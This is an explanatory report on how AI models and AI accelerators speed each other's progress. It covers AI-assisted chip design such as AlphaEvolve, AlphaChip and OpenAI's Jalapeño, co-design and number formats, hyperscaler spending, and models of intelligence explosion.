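# Feedback loops between AI software and AI chips, and whether governance can interrupt them

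## What are the feedback loops between AI software and AI chips?

Developers train modern AI models with a program that adjusts billions of numbers inside the model until its output fits a large body of data. Training takes an enormous amount of arithmetic, as does inference, which means running the finished model for users. Both are done on accelerators, chips that specialise in the calculations inside AI models. For years, better accelerators have led to more capable models. Engineers now also use AI models to design accelerators, write the code that runs on them and carry out parts of AI research. Better chips can therefore lead to better AI, which can in turn help produce better chips. How strong this feedback loop is, and whether it could keep speeding up by itself, is disputed. The practical question for governments is where, if anywhere, law and policy could interrupt it.

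### One turn of the loop

Google offers a clear example, since it both trains models and designs chips. In May 2025, its AI laboratory reported that AlphaEvolve, a coding agent that runs on Google's main family of models, Gemini, had rewritten an arithmetic circuit to remove unnecessary bits (Google DeepMind, 2025). The circuit performs matrix multiplication, the operation that takes up most of an AI model's work. The rewrite was in Verilog, a standard language for describing a chip's logic, so human designers could read it. The new circuit had to pass checks that it still worked correctly, and Google then put it into an upcoming version of its AI accelerator, the Tensor Processing Unit (TPU).

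A year later, in Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2026), chief scientist Jeff Dean wrote of "TPU brains helping design next-generation TPU bodies". TPUs, in turn, have powered Gemini for years, according to *Our eighth generation TPUs* by Amin Vahdat, Google's chief technologist for AI and infrastructure. So a Gemini model finds a leaner circuit for a new TPU, that TPU trains or runs a later Gemini model, and the later model can work on the next chip.

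Dean did not quantify the gain, and one leaner circuit is a small part of a chip. The example shows that the loop exists but gives little evidence of its strength. There are other reported examples. Google DeepMind's *How AlphaChip transformed computer chip design* claims that every TPU generation since 2020 has used layouts from an earlier AI system, and OpenAI (2026) credits its own models with speeding up parts of the design of its first chip, Jalapeño.

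### From design tool to AI laboratory

Engineers describe a chip's logic in code, using a language such as Verilog. Electronic design automation (EDA) software turns that code into a physical layout of billions of transistors and checks it for errors. Two American firms, Synopsys and Cadence, lead the EDA market.

The chip designers who buy these tools are also mostly American. Nvidia is the largest, and its graphics processors (GPUs) became the standard accelerators. AMD and Google compete with it. Meta recently moved to Google's TPUs, according to Tom's Hardware's *Google reworks TPU silicon into specialized systems for agents and security*. AI laboratories have also begun to design chips. OpenAI did so to secure more computing capacity, cut costs and depend less on Nvidia, according to Axios' *OpenAI fires up "Jalapeño," its first homegrown AI chip* (2026).

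None of these designers makes its own accelerators. They send the finished design to a fab, a factory that makes chips, in a step called tape-out. Fabs depend on lithography machines, which use light to project the circuit pattern onto a silicon wafer. The finest patterns need extreme ultraviolet light, and only ASML, in the Netherlands, sells machines that produce it. Japanese firms supply much of the remaining equipment and many of the chemicals. TSMC, in Taiwan, makes most of the world's advanced accelerators.

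An accelerator also needs high-bandwidth memory (HBM), stacks of memory chips beside the processor that feed it data fast enough to keep it busy. Two South Korean companies, SK Hynix and Samsung, make most of it. Google's TPU 8t, a chip for training AI models, has 216 gigabytes of HBM.

Finished accelerators go into data centres, more of them in the United States than in any other country. Data centres link the chips in very large groups, such as the TPU 8t "superpod" of 9,600 chips. Vahdat writes that electric power, as well as chip supply, now limits what data centres can do. The laboratories that train the leading models, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, are at the end of the chain.

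A single product can involve companies across most of this supply chain. For Google's eighth generation of TPUs, the American firm Broadcom handles the training chip and Taiwan's MediaTek handles the inference chip, according to The Next Web's *Google splits its next TPU in two*. MediaTek has reportedly asked TSMC for seven times as much capacity for advanced packaging, the step that joins processor and memory. Anthropic, which competes with Google in AI models, will be among the first customers.

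### Three loops

AI could speed up this chain at different points. *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* (Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill, 2025), a paper from the Oxford research institute Forethought, gives the standard division into three loops, based on what AI improves.

In the **software loop**, AI improves algorithms, training data and the techniques that developers apply after the main training run. These improvements produce better AI on the same chips, which then improves the software further. The central case is a laboratory where AI does all the research and engineering that its technical staff do now.

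In the **chip technology loop**, AI does the research and design work of companies such as Nvidia, TSMC and ASML, so the same number of factories produces more powerful chips. AlphaEvolve's circuit is one example.

In the **chip production loop**, AI and robots increase the number of chips by mining and transporting raw materials and by building and operating fabs. The extra chips lead to better AI, which designs better robots to build more fabs.

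More or better chips help AI even if the software doesn't change. A developer can use the extra computing power to train a more capable model, or for inference, to run more copies of the same model at once. When the model does research, more copies can do more research in parallel.

Davidson and colleagues expect AI to take over software work first, then chip technology, then chip production. Software work happens entirely on computers, and AI laboratories can record their own staff doing it and train models on the recordings. Knowledge of chip technology often passes from master to apprentice inside firms other than AI laboratories, and testing an idea requires a physical experiment. Chip production needs advanced robots, and AI has progressed slowly in robotics. Time lags also grow in this order, from months to train a model to years to build a fab.

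The loops also differ in how much of the supply chain they use. A software loop needs only a laboratory and a data centre with existing chips, and Davidson and colleagues think it would most likely run in the United States, perhaps inside one company. A chip technology loop also needs the semiconductor firms of Taiwan, South Korea, Japan and the Netherlands. If the loop includes chip production too, countries with a strong industrial base and permissive regulation, such as China and the Gulf states, become more important. These differences make it important to know whether the software loop could sustain acceleration alone. If it could, it would be able to continue on existing chips even after a government cut off the supply of new ones.

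The division into three is somewhat arbitrary, as its inventors admit. Designing a chip at Nvidia and improving a lithography machine at ASML both count as chip technology, yet a new design can go to an existing fab within weeks, while a new machine has to be built and installed first. The division also leaves out money. In 80,000 Hours' *How AI-driven feedback loops could make things very crazy, very fast*, the "hardware" loop is one in which chips run AI that earns revenue, the revenue pays for more chips, and those chips make the AI better. This commercial loop can run while people do all the work in the fabs, so it differs from a chip production loop in which robots do that work.

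### Putting software and chips on one scale

Researchers use two quantities, algorithmic efficiency and effective compute, to compare gains in software with gains in chips. Algorithmic efficiency is the inverse of the training compute (the total amount of calculation in training) that a developer needs to reach a given level of capability. If a model took 1,000 accelerators and three months to train last year, and better methods now allow 250 of the same accelerators to train an equally capable one in the same time, algorithmic efficiency has risen fourfold. Effective compute is computing power multiplied by algorithmic efficiency. A laboratory that kept its 1,000 accelerators now has as much effective compute as 4,000 would have provided under last year's methods. If it also bought another 1,000, it would have as much as 8,000 would have provided.

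*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) measures progress partly by the training needed to predict text as well as GPT-2, a language model OpenAI released in 2019. The training needed fell by a factor of 700 between 2019 and 2026, or about 2.5-fold a year. For frontier AI as a whole, Davidson and colleagues (2025) cited estimates that compute was rising 4.2-fold a year and efficiency threefold, and put the growth of effective compute at roughly tenfold a year.

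Multiplying the two quantities assumes that a better algorithm helps as much on a few chips as on many, which may not be true. Cunningham and colleagues discuss 2025 work by Hans Gundlach and others, who found that algorithmic progress in the main phase of training ran at about 1.5-fold a year for small training runs and 2.5-fold for the largest. If this difference is inherent to the algorithms, a laboratory whose stock of chips stopped growing would gain less from new ideas, and the software loop would depend on chips more than its definition suggests. Alternatively, Cunningham and colleagues suggest, researchers may have found methods that work well at large scale because compute was growing every year, which made those methods the ones worth looking for.

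### Loop, automation, acceleration, explosion

The idea of AI improving AI predates AI chips. In 1965 the mathematician I. J. Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses all the intellectual activities of any human. Designing machines is one of those activities, so, he argued, "an ultraintelligent machine could design even better machines", and an "intelligence explosion" would "unquestionably" follow. In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, the philosopher Toby Ord (2026) states a step that Good left implicit, that the process repeats as a first AI creates a second and the second creates a third. Ray Solomonoff in 1985, and later Hans Moravec, applied the idea to chips, writing equations in which AI labour speeds up Moore's Law, the regular doubling of the number of transistors on a chip.

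Good claims too much when he writes "unquestionably". Cunningham and colleagues separate several things that his argument doesn't distinguish, and each can occur without the one that seems to follow it.

A *feedback loop* exists whenever the outputs of a system today become its inputs tomorrow. Most technologies arguably have one. EDA tools run on chips that earlier EDA tools helped to design, and for decades that circle has turned without putting chip engineers out of work. Gemini 4, Google's newest family of models, is a case from AI itself. DeepMind's new head, Koray Kavukcuoglu, attributes part of its gains to recursive self-improvement, the common name for AI that helps to build better AI, yet he says that Google will never wholly give up human oversight. (He was speaking to the *Financial Times*, in an interview summarised in Xataka's *Gemini 4 ha dado un salto enorme en calidad*.)

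*Full automation* of AI research means that AI does all of it. This requires automatability, which Cunningham and colleagues define as AI's ability to autonomously make improvements at least equal to those of human researchers, at equal cost. Humans might keep their jobs for some time after AI gains this ability, because firms adopt new tools slowly or regulation requires people.

Progress can slow down even when research is fully automated. Suppose AI does all the research in a laboratory whose stock of chips never grows. Every doubling of algorithmic efficiency lets the same chips run twice as many AI researchers. But suppose also that ideas get harder to find, so that each doubling takes four times as much research effort as the one before. With twice as many researchers to do four times the work, each doubling takes twice as long as the last. If the first takes a year, the second takes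 two years and the third takes four. Replacing humans with AI may well have sped up the laboratory's progress at the start, as Davidson and colleagues expect when AI first takes over a loop, but progress slows after that.

*Self-sustaining acceleration* is AI progress that keeps speeding up with no growth in outside inputs such as human labour or purchased compute. Human labour can stay constant under this definition, so acceleration could begin before automation is complete. It will begin only if the gains from each round of improvement outweigh the growing difficulty of the next.

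A feedback loop can also run out of room for improvement. Cunningham and colleagues give the example of kernels, small programs that each carry out one operation on an accelerator. If kernels already reach 50 per cent of the possible efficiency, AI can at most double their efficiency. Or suppose that training consists of two processes that each use half the compute, and AI is good at improving only one. Even if that process no longer needed any compute, the total would fall only by half. Cunningham and colleagues call such episodes of limited improvement "growth spurts".

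An *intelligence explosion*, in their strict sense, is a rise in AI capabilities to infinity in finite time. Ord is not sure that anyone in the field expects this to happen literally; the mathematics describes very steep growth before some limit takes over. If each doubling in the imaginary laboratory takes the same research effort as the last, the workforce still doubles each time. The doublings then take a year, six months, three months and so on, so infinitely many of them fit into two years.

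If successive doublings take a year, half a year, a third of a year, a quarter of a year and so on, each is quicker than the last, but the total time grows without limit, so capability never reaches infinity. Ord shows that growth of roughly this kind is mathematically possible, though the usual models of AI progress leave it out. It is faster than any exponential but is not an explosion in the strict sense, which requires capability to reach infinity by some finite date. Davidson and colleagues use "intelligence explosion" more loosely, for any loop that makes AI progress very fast, and set no threshold, so their estimates of its likelihood are for a different event.

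Ord adds that, however large the gain from each trip around the loop, capability cannot reach infinity in finite time unless the time per trip shrinks towards zero. This condition applies to the time needed to make a chip as well as the time needed to train a model.

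## How do chip makers and AI developers drive each other's progress?

Advances in chips and AI models would support each other even if no AI had ever designed a circuit. AI developers design their models to run well on the accelerators they can buy, and chip makers design their next accelerators to suit the models their customers run. This is called co-design. Successful models also bring in revenue and investment that pay for more chips.

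### Why some methods win

A research idea can succeed because it suits the computers of its day, even if a rival idea has more promise. Hooker (2020) named this effect in *The Hardware Lottery*. Her main example is the deep neural network, the many-layered program behind today's AI models. Researchers had most of the necessary algorithms by the end of the 1980s, but the field widely accepted deep networks only in the 2010s.

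Hooker attributes much of the delay to CPUs, the general-purpose processors that researchers had at the time. A CPU works through instructions one after another and fetches data from memory along a single channel, which made CPUs too slow to train a neural network with many layers. GPUs, which companies had built for video games, could run the many simple calculations in a network's matrix multiplications at the same time. In 2012, Google researchers used 16,000 CPU cores for a network that classified cats. A year later, researchers solved the same task with two CPU cores and four GPUs.

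Capsule networks may have lost out because they didn't suit the available chips. Their designers wanted to improve on standard image models, which struggle to recognise rotated objects. Capsule networks run reasonably well on CPUs but very poorly on GPUs and TPUs. It is hard to know whether they would have succeeded on other chips. Hooker acknowledges this problem for such cases in general, since an idea that failed may simply have been worse.

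Chip makers have good reason to stay with established methods. Hooker wrote in 2020 that a new chip typically cost $30 million to $80 million, took two to three years to develop, and paid off only if customers kept using it for the same purpose for more than three years. Matrix multiplication was a safe purpose to design for. *Beyond Moore's Law* (2025) warns that if makers optimise chips for transformers, the design behind most large language models, developers of generative AI may neglect alternatives such as text diffusion, which refines a whole passage at once. Researchers can also encourage new kinds of hardware. *First Tragedy, then Parse* (2023) advises them to write software for such hardware before it is widely available, because this creates a market for it. But co-design usually speeds up progress on established methods and makes it more expensive to switch to others.

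### Shorter numbers, faster chips

A computer stores each number in an AI model using a fixed number of bits. Sixteen bits can represent 65,536 different values, eight bits 256, and four bits only 16. Shorter numbers take up less memory, move faster between memory and processor, and need smaller circuits for multiplication. On Nvidia's recent accelerators, halving the number of bits roughly doubles the peak speed. But using fewer bits increases rounding error, which builds up over the many small adjustments in a training run and can spoil the run.

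Developers mostly used short number formats for inference first and took longer to learn how to train with them. Nvidia's Hopper generation of chips, which includes the H100, can calculate with 8-bit numbers, and the company supplied software for 8-bit training. Even so, *Insights into DeepSeek-V3* (Zhao, Deng and colleagues, 2025) reports that no large open-source model had used 8-bit training before the Chinese company DeepSeek released DeepSeek-V3 in 2024. Such delays are normal, since the research institute Epoch AI found that new number formats took three to four years to come into wide use in past cycles.

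DeepSeek made 8-bit training work by splitting the model's numbers into blocks, each with its own scaling factor. If every value in a block is close to 0.001, the chip can store values close to 1 and a scaling factor of 0.001 to multiply them by. In tests on models of 16 billion and 230 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model), accuracy was less than 0.25 per cent worse than with 16-bit numbers.

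Nvidia's Hopper chips rounded too coarsely when adding up products, and their matrix units could not apply scaling factors for blocks of numbers, so partial results had to move to another part of the chip. DeepSeek asked chip makers to fix both problems. Nvidia's next generation, Blackwell, applies the scaling factors inside the matrix unit. DeepSeek's request is unlikely to have caused this change, since a chip takes years to develop and Epoch AI's sales data show that Nvidia was already selling Blackwell chips in late 2024, the year DeepSeek-V3 came out. Nvidia and DeepSeek had been working on the same problem, one in hardware and the other in software.

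Blackwell also added fast 4-bit arithmetic. *Pretraining Large Language Models with NVFP4* (2025) reports training a 12-billion-parameter model in Nvidia's 4-bit format on 10 trillion tokens (fragments of text). The model's error stayed close to that of an 8-bit version, with a small gap late in training, and it did slightly worse on coding. *What Matters for NVFP4 Training* (2026) compares several 4-bit methods on medium-sized models and leaves open whether the results hold for larger production runs. Nvidia has already given 4-bit arithmetic priority in the B300, a later Blackwell chip, raising its speed by about half and giving up most of the speed in 64-bit arithmetic, which scientific simulations need.

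This source of speed will run out, because a 4-bit number can be halved only twice more. Other improvements have contributed as well, including more transistors and higher power. Epoch AI's sales data convert each chip's computing power into "H100 equivalents", which gives a rough comparison across generations and makers:

| Chip | Maker | Computing power (H100 = 1) | Power draw (watts) |
|---|---|---|---|
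| A100 | Nvidia | 0.32 | 400 |
| H100 | Nvidia | 1.00 | 700 |
| TPU v4 | Google | 0.14 | 340 |
| TPU v5p | Google | 0.46 | 540 |
| TPU v6e | Google | 0.93 | 380 |
| Ascend 910B | Huawei | 0.35 | 400 |
| Ascend 910C | Huawei | 0.77 | 700 |

The H100 is about three times as fast as the A100 it replaced. But Epoch estimates its price at $25,000, compared with $12,000 for the A100, so buyers got only about 1.5 times as much computing power per dollar. Customers still switch to new chips quickly. According to the technology site The Decoder, by January 2026 the newer B300 brought in most of Nvidia's AI revenue and the H100 less than a tenth.

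### A model built around its chips

DeepSeek went to great lengths to fit its V3 model to its hardware. It trained the model on 2,048 H800s, a version of the H100 that Nvidia had slowed down to comply with American export rules. The links between GPUs in the same server carried 400 gigabytes a second, compared with 900 for the H100.

Slow links are a particular problem for a mixture-of-experts model such as DeepSeek-V3, which has 671 billion parameters but uses only 37 billion for each token. A routing step sends the token to eight of 256 "experts", or separate blocks of parameters. The experts are spread across many GPUs, so tokens constantly travel between chips.

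Even on the H800, the links inside a server were about four times as fast as the network between servers. Zhao and colleagues describe a set-up with eight servers and 32 experts on each. If a token's eight experts were all on different servers, the token would have to cross the slow network eight times. DeepSeek therefore limited each token to experts on at most four servers. The token crosses the network once for each server and then moves along the faster internal links, so it makes at most four crossings. In effect, the speed of the network limits which experts can work on the same token. The workaround also used up to 20 of each GPU's processing blocks to handle traffic during training, which left fewer for calculation. DeepSeek asked chip makers for a separate processor to handle the traffic.

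Memory limits also shaped DeepSeek-V3's design. As a model generates text, it stores a record of the text so far. DeepSeek-V3 compresses this record to about 70 kilobytes per token, compared with 516 for Meta's Llama 3.1 405B.

DeepSeek also reports a small example of the hardware lottery. Its engineers designed LogFMT, a number format that stores the logarithms of values. On models of about 7 billion parameters, training with the 8-bit version was more accurate than with the standard 8-bit formats. But the Hopper chips had no circuits for LogFMT, and converting the numbers could have added 50 to 100 per cent to the work of sending them between chips, so DeepSeek dropped it. This is better evidence for Hooker's argument than capsule networks are, because the engineers measured both the format's benefit and the extra work that ruled it out.

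Export controls may force Chinese developers to move from Nvidia to Huawei's Ascend chips, and they would then have to redo much of this fitting. In the table, the 910C appears to be not far behind the H100 in raw computing power, but that measure doesn't cover links, memory or software.

### CUDA and the laboratories' own chips

Software can lock in a method as well. Hooker notes that until the mid-1990s AI researchers favoured LISP and Prolog, languages well suited to logic but poorly to neural networks. The equivalent today is CUDA, the software developers use to program Nvidia's GPUs, which comes with large libraries of ready-made kernels for common operations. If a company that has built its systems on CUDA wants to use another maker's chips, its engineers have to replace or retune kernels, check that the results still match and learn new tools. The more code developers write for CUDA,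 the more reason they have to keep buying from Nvidia.

As a result, Nvidia can charge high prices. It reported a gross margin of 74.8 per cent for the quarter that ended in October 2026, so making and supplying its products cost only about a quarter of its revenue. A laboratory that designs its own chip avoids Nvidia's margin, but it still has to pay a fab and usually a design partner.

An AI developer can also design a chip for exactly the work it needs done. OpenAI's Jalapeño, which it designed with Broadcom, only does inference. TechInsights' *OpenAI Jalapeño* explains that the chip saves power by keeping the model's parameters in place inside it while the data moves past them. This suits inference because the model uses the same parameters to answer billions of requests. In OpenAI's own benchmarks, Jalapeño beat chips from Nvidia and others on three open models, according to Axios' *OpenAI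 says its Jalapeño chip offers spicy performance*. Anthropic has confirmed that it wants to design chips too.

OpenAI had to create its own programming system, Gluon, to do without CUDA. TechInsights calls the immature software a weak point, though OpenAI is using its AI models to write and port kernels. If AI becomes good at this, leaving Nvidia will get cheaper for everyone. OpenAI still depends on Nvidia for training. TechInsights expects Jalapeño to take over only the models where it clearly saves money, while giving OpenAI more bargaining power.

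In-house design reduces the problem Hooker identified, that independent chip makers have to guess what their customers will run in three years. An AI developer that designs its own chips can design them for models it is still planning.

### From revenue to chips and back

Co-design makes each chip more useful, while revenue from AI pays for more chips. Cunningham and colleagues include this commercial loop in their model of AI progress because growing revenue could relieve a shortage of computing power that would otherwise slow research.

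"Hyperscalers", the companies with the largest data centres, do most of the buying. Fitzgerald (2026) calculated in *Follow the CAPEX* that Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Meta together had over $210 billion of capital spending in the third quarter of 2026, 84 per cent more than a year earlier. They expect to spend $720 billion to $740 billion in the whole year. Vanguard's *Hyperscaler capital expenditures (actual and consensus)* gives a higher total of $777 billion for 2026, up from $97 billion in 2020 and $416 billion in 2025.

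Much of this goes to Nvidia, whose data-centre revenue rose 110 per cent in a year to $107.6 billion in the quarter to October 2026. Hyperscalers accounted for $60.1 billion of that, according to NDTV Profit's *Nvidia Q3 Earnings*. Not all of the money goes back into the loop, as Nvidia returned $28.1 billion to shareholders and spent $9.2 billion on operating expenses, which include its research.

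Epoch AI estimates that the world's AI computing capacity has grown about 3.3-fold a year since 2022. Its more recent figures point to slower growth. The capacity added each quarter grew about sixfold in 2023 but has grown only about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. If additions keep growing at that rate, total capacity will eventually grow about 2.5-fold a year too, because recent chips will make up most of it.

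Higher spending appears to explain somewhat more of this growth than better chips do. Hyperscalers' capital spending has risen about 70 per cent a year, according to an analysis by Epoch AI. If new capacity grows 2.5-fold while spending grows 1.7-fold, each dollar buys about 1.5 times as much capacity as the year before. This figure is rough because capital spending also pays for buildings and non-AI servers, and part of the apparent gain may come from companies shifting their budgets towards AI chips.

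Even this growth has not kept up with the largest training runs. The compute used to train frontier language models has risen about fivefold a year since 2020, according to Epoch AI, so the leading laboratories have needed a growing share of the world's chips. Epoch thinks most AI compute still goes elsewhere, which leaves these laboratories room to take more. But it also says the whole build-out would have to speed up for scaling to continue, and AI capital spending is already close to $1 trillion a year.

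### Investors are paying ahead of users

The economic loop is weaker than these figures suggest if the money for chips comes mainly from investors hoping for future returns. There is good evidence that AI revenue does not cover the cost. Epoch AI found that the operating cash flow of five hyperscalers (the four above and Oracle) was growing only 23 per cent a year, and projected that capital spending would overtake it around the third quarter of 2026. The projection was roughly right. In their most recent quarter, the five spent $230.4 billion on property and equipment, $31.8 billion more than their combined operating cash flow, according to PYMNTS's *Big Tech Doubles Capital Spending as AI Buyers Look for a Payoff*. Only Microsoft covered its spending. The cash flow includes money from advertising and online shopping, so AI customers pay for even less of the build-out than the totals suggest.

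The companies have borrowed much of the difference. The five issued $218 billion of bonds in the first nine months of 2026, according to LaC News24's *Big tech, utili record ma Wall Street trema*. Chip makers have started to support their customers financially. Nvidia, AMD and Broadcom are backing Meta's plan to issue $95 billion of securities, according to Finance.ua's *Техногиганты потеряли $900 млрд капитализации из-за ИИ*, and TechInsights writes that Nvidia is guaranteeing OpenAI's investments. If AI revenue disappoints, these chip makers could lose orders and have to cover their customers' debts at the same time.

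The spending may still be sound. All five companies are profitable, and demand is real. Microsoft's cloud business, Azure, grew 48 per cent in the third quarter, and none of the 180 technology executives PYMNTS surveyed at large American companies planned to cut their AI budget. Companies pay for data centres years before they earn the money back, so even a good investment can have early quarters in which spending exceeds cash flow.

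Growth in computing capacity that depends on money from bondholders or search advertising is not self-sustaining, because that money comes from outside the feedback loop. The rise in capacity since 2022 is therefore weak evidence that AI can pay for its own expansion. The loop can also run faster than revenue would allow, because expectations about a convincing new model can raise money for chips long before the model earns any.

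The same expectations can fall while AI is still improving. According to S&P Global (2026), an investment cycle turns when the return on the next investment no longer exceeds the cost of financing it. Some investors think that point is close. In a November 2026 Bank of America survey cited by PYMNTS, 52 per cent of fund managers expected at least one hyperscaler to announce a spending cut within six months. Decisions by a few companies could have a large effect, because five hyperscalers held about 71 per cent of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025. A cut would reduce orders for new chips, but the installed ones would keep running.

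Analysts expect spending to rise to about $1.1 trillion in 2027 and then stay between $1.1 trillion and $1.2 trillion until 2030, according to forecasts presented by Vanguard. If they are right, the capacity added each year will grow only as fast as chip performance per dollar, perhaps 1.5-fold a year instead of 2.5-fold. But recent forecasts have been far too low. Wall Street's estimate for 2026 rose from about $485 billion in January to $730 billion in July, according to The Next Web (2026).

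## How much of chip design does AI now do?

AI now does some of the work at nearly every stage of chip design, and a few companies report that it does almost all of it at one or two stages. People still decide what a chip should do and when a design is ready for the fab. The effect on the chip technology loop depends on whether AI makes chips better, speeds up their design, or both.

### From architecture to tape-out

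Designers begin with the architecture, which sets out how many calculating units a chip will have, how much memory it needs and how data will move. Engineers then write register-transfer level (RTL) code, which describes the chip's logic. In verification, they check that this code does what the designers intended. The last two stages are physical layout and tape-out.

| Stage | What AI does | What people still do |
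|---|---|---|
| Architecture | Compares options and estimates their performance | Set the goals and choose the overall design |
| RTL | Writes and edits code, finds smaller or faster arithmetic circuits | Write the specification and review changes |
| Verification | Writes tests, looks for failures and suggests fixes | Decide what counts as correct behaviour |
| Physical layout | Searches for better positions for blocks and wires | Set limits on area, power and timing, and judge the result |
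| Tape-out | Helps with the final checks | Approve the design and commit the money to make it |

The first AI-based electronic design automation tools, from the early 2020s, only looked for better ways to implement designs that engineers had already settled on, according to Tom's Hardware's *Silicon is starting to design silicon*. An engineer set the targets, ran each tool and decided what to try next. By 2024, Cadence and Synopsys could both point to hundreds of finished designs that had used such tools. Newer AI agents can run several tools in turn, read the results, change the design and repeat until they meet the target.

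Vendors claim large savings from these agents. Synopsys reports producing validated RTL up to 50 times as fast in one selected workflow, and Cadence and Siemens have announced agents for similar work. But *Between Spark and Silicon* (Wang, 2026) points out that the companies chose different tasks and baselines. Their figures also don't measure how long it takes to deliver a whole chip.

Faster coding may not speed up a project much. Wang gives the example of a one-line change to a control signal that reaches many parts of a chip. It takes seconds to write but can alter layout and timing over a wide area, so engineers have to repeat many checks. An agent that misreads the specification can also write tests that contain the same mistake, so its faulty circuit passes. In a vendor-sponsored survey from 2024 that Wang cites, only 14 per cent of chip projects produced a working chip at the first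 attempt, and 75 per cent ran late. After a failed attempt, the design has to go through manufacturing again, so better verification could save more time than faster coding.

### How AlphaChip lays out a chip

Google's AlphaChip automates floorplanning, one step in physical layout. A chip contains large ready-made blocks called macros, many of them memory, and often millions of standard cells, which are tiny circuits that each carry out a simple operation. The positions of the macros affect the length of the wires, and long wires make a chip slower and less efficient. Human engineers need months to produce a floorplan, according to the *Nature* paper that introduced the method, *A graph placement methodology for fast chip design* (Mirhoseini, Goldie and colleagues, 2021).

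Cheng, Kahng and colleagues (2023), in *An Updated Assessment of Reinforcement Learning for Macro Placement*, describe how AlphaChip works. It divides the chip's surface into a grid and places the macros on it one at a time. Once all the macros are in place, a conventional algorithm positions the standard cells in clusters. Only then does AlphaChip receive a reward, which is higher when the layout has a lower cost:

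cost = wire length + ½ × density + ½ × congestion

Density measures how tightly the parts are packed, and congestion measures how many wires have to run through the same space. One AlphaChip layout of a public test block scored 0.092 for wire length, 0.509 for density and 0.829 for congestion, which gave it a cost of 0.761. AlphaChip uses reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and reward. It tries a very large number of layouts and gradually becomes more likely to make the moves that lead to low costs.

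AlphaChip can also apply what it learned on earlier designs to a new one. Google first trained it on 20 blocks from its TPUs. *That Chip Has Sailed* (Goldie, Mirhoseini and Dean, 2024) reports that, for an open-source processor, a version without this training took 48 hours to approach the quality that the pre-trained version reached in six.

Google has used AlphaChip's layouts in its products. Goldie and colleagues count ten in the TPU v5e, which taped out in August 2020, 15 in the v5p a year later, 25 in Trillium in October 2022, and seven in Axion, a Google CPU. Each layout covers one block of a chip, and Google did not use AlphaChip for every block. Google's *3 things to know about Ironwood, our latest TPU* also says AlphaChip produced layouts for recent TPUs, but according to Tom's Hardware, the company has given few details of AlphaChip's progress since 2024.

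### The dispute over the 2021 paper

Mirhoseini and colleagues claimed that AlphaChip took under six hours to produce floorplans that matched or beat those of human experts on every key measure. Other researchers found this hard to check because, according to *The False Dawn* (Markov, 2023), the paper withheld most of the inputs they would have needed.

Igor Markov, a specialist in chip layout, compared two evaluations of AlphaChip and concluded that it did worse than human designers, commercial software and simulated annealing. Simulated annealing, a method from the 1980s, makes random changes to a layout. At first it accepts some changes that make the layout worse, to avoid getting stuck early on, and it gradually accepts fewer of them.

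One of the two evaluations came from another team at Google. The other came from Cheng and colleagues at the University of California, San Diego, who had tried to replicate AlphaChip. Goldie and colleagues replied that the San Diego group hadn't run the method as published. The group had skipped pre-training, collected experience with 26 parallel processes instead of 512, stopped training too early and used test designs for older manufacturing processes.

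Goldie and colleagues also objected that Markov had helped write the Google evaluation without disclosing it, and that he worked for Synopsys, which sells competing tools. A Google committee had declined to publish that evaluation because it thought the experiments didn't support the conclusions. Goldie and colleagues had a stake in the dispute too, since they were defending their own invention.

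*Nature* added a warning to the paper in September 2023 and started a second review. A year later it removed the warning and published an addendum by the paper's authors. Goldie and colleagues say the review found entirely in their favour. This is evidence against Markov's accusations of misconduct, but the addendum is not an independent replication. At the same time, Google DeepMind released a pre-trained version of AlphaChip, which made a fairer test possible.

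Cheng and colleagues then repeated their work with Google's pre-trained model. They used 256 parallel processes, doubled the recommended amount of training and added designs for a 7-nanometre manufacturing process. On Google's public test block, their AlphaChip runs scored better than Google's published reference run, so the researchers had probably set AlphaChip up correctly. Simulated annealing still did slightly better, scoring 0.750 against AlphaChip's 0.761 (lower is better). It took about 11 hours on one server, while AlphaChip took 55 hours on eight GPUs and several servers.

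The results on nine other test cases were more mixed. Annealing scored better than the pre-trained AlphaChip on the optimization objective in six and had shorter wires in seven, but AlphaChip's layouts had better timing in six. A commercial tool from Cadence produced the shortest wires in eight of the nine. Human experts generally beat AlphaChip on the larger designs.

AlphaChip's reward may be part of the problem, because it is based on an estimate of layout quality that can differ from the quality of the finished layout. On one large processor design, a human expert's layout scored much worse on this estimate than AlphaChip's (1.26 against 0.97, where lower is better). But after the EDA software had completed both layouts, the expert's had 22 per cent less wire, better timing and slightly lower power use.

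Goldie and colleagues consider it unfair to compare AlphaChip with closed commercial software that came out years later and might have borrowed from it. To check whether this mattered, Cheng and colleagues tried older versions of the Cadence tool on one design and got similar results. In a blind internal test at Google in May 2020, AlphaChip beat one commercial tool by 13 blocks to 4 and another by 15 to 1, with a few ties. Licence terms forbid Google from publishing the comparison in full.

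It is still unclear whether AlphaChip made TPUs better than the best other methods would have. The TPU blocks are secret, and AlphaChip may do better on them than on public designs because it trained on similar blocks. As of November 2025, Cheng and colleagues knew of no published replication by an outside group, and parts of the code and data were still unavailable. Google has kept using the layouts, which is good evidence that they work. Goldie and colleagues plausibly argue that Google would never risk a multi-billion-dollar chip project to make a research paper look good. But a layout can be good enough for a TPU without being better than what annealing or a commercial tool would have produced.

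### Nvidia's smaller circuits

Nvidia has used AI on much smaller parts of a chip, where AI's designs are easier to compare with human ones. Its NVCell program lays out standard cells. According to *How Nvidia Uses AI to Design Chips*, NVCell does overnight on a single GPU what used to take eight engineers about ten months, and its cells are at least as good as human-designed ones in size, power and speed.

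A second Nvidia program, PrefixRL, uses reinforcement learning to design arithmetic circuits. One of its adders, a circuit that sums two 64-bit numbers, takes up 25 per cent less area than one produced by standard design software. Bill Dally, Nvidia's chief scientist, called such designs "bizarre" and said they were 20 to 30 per cent better than human designs. These are Nvidia's own figures, and they apply to individual circuits, so the gain for a whole GPU is much smaller.

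Nvidia also trains language models on its own RTL and engineering documents, which EDA vendors can't get. But Tom's Hardware notes that the company distinguishes this kind of automation from autonomous chip design.

### Jalapeño, from concept to silicon

OpenAI's Jalapeño is the best example so far of a complete data-centre accelerator that AI helped design and that exists in silicon. People remained responsible for its architecture. OpenAI's models then helped the team explore ways to build it, sped up testing and verification, and improved its arithmetic circuits, according to OpenAI's *Jalapeño’s first results show industry-leading speed and efficiency in AI inference* (2026).

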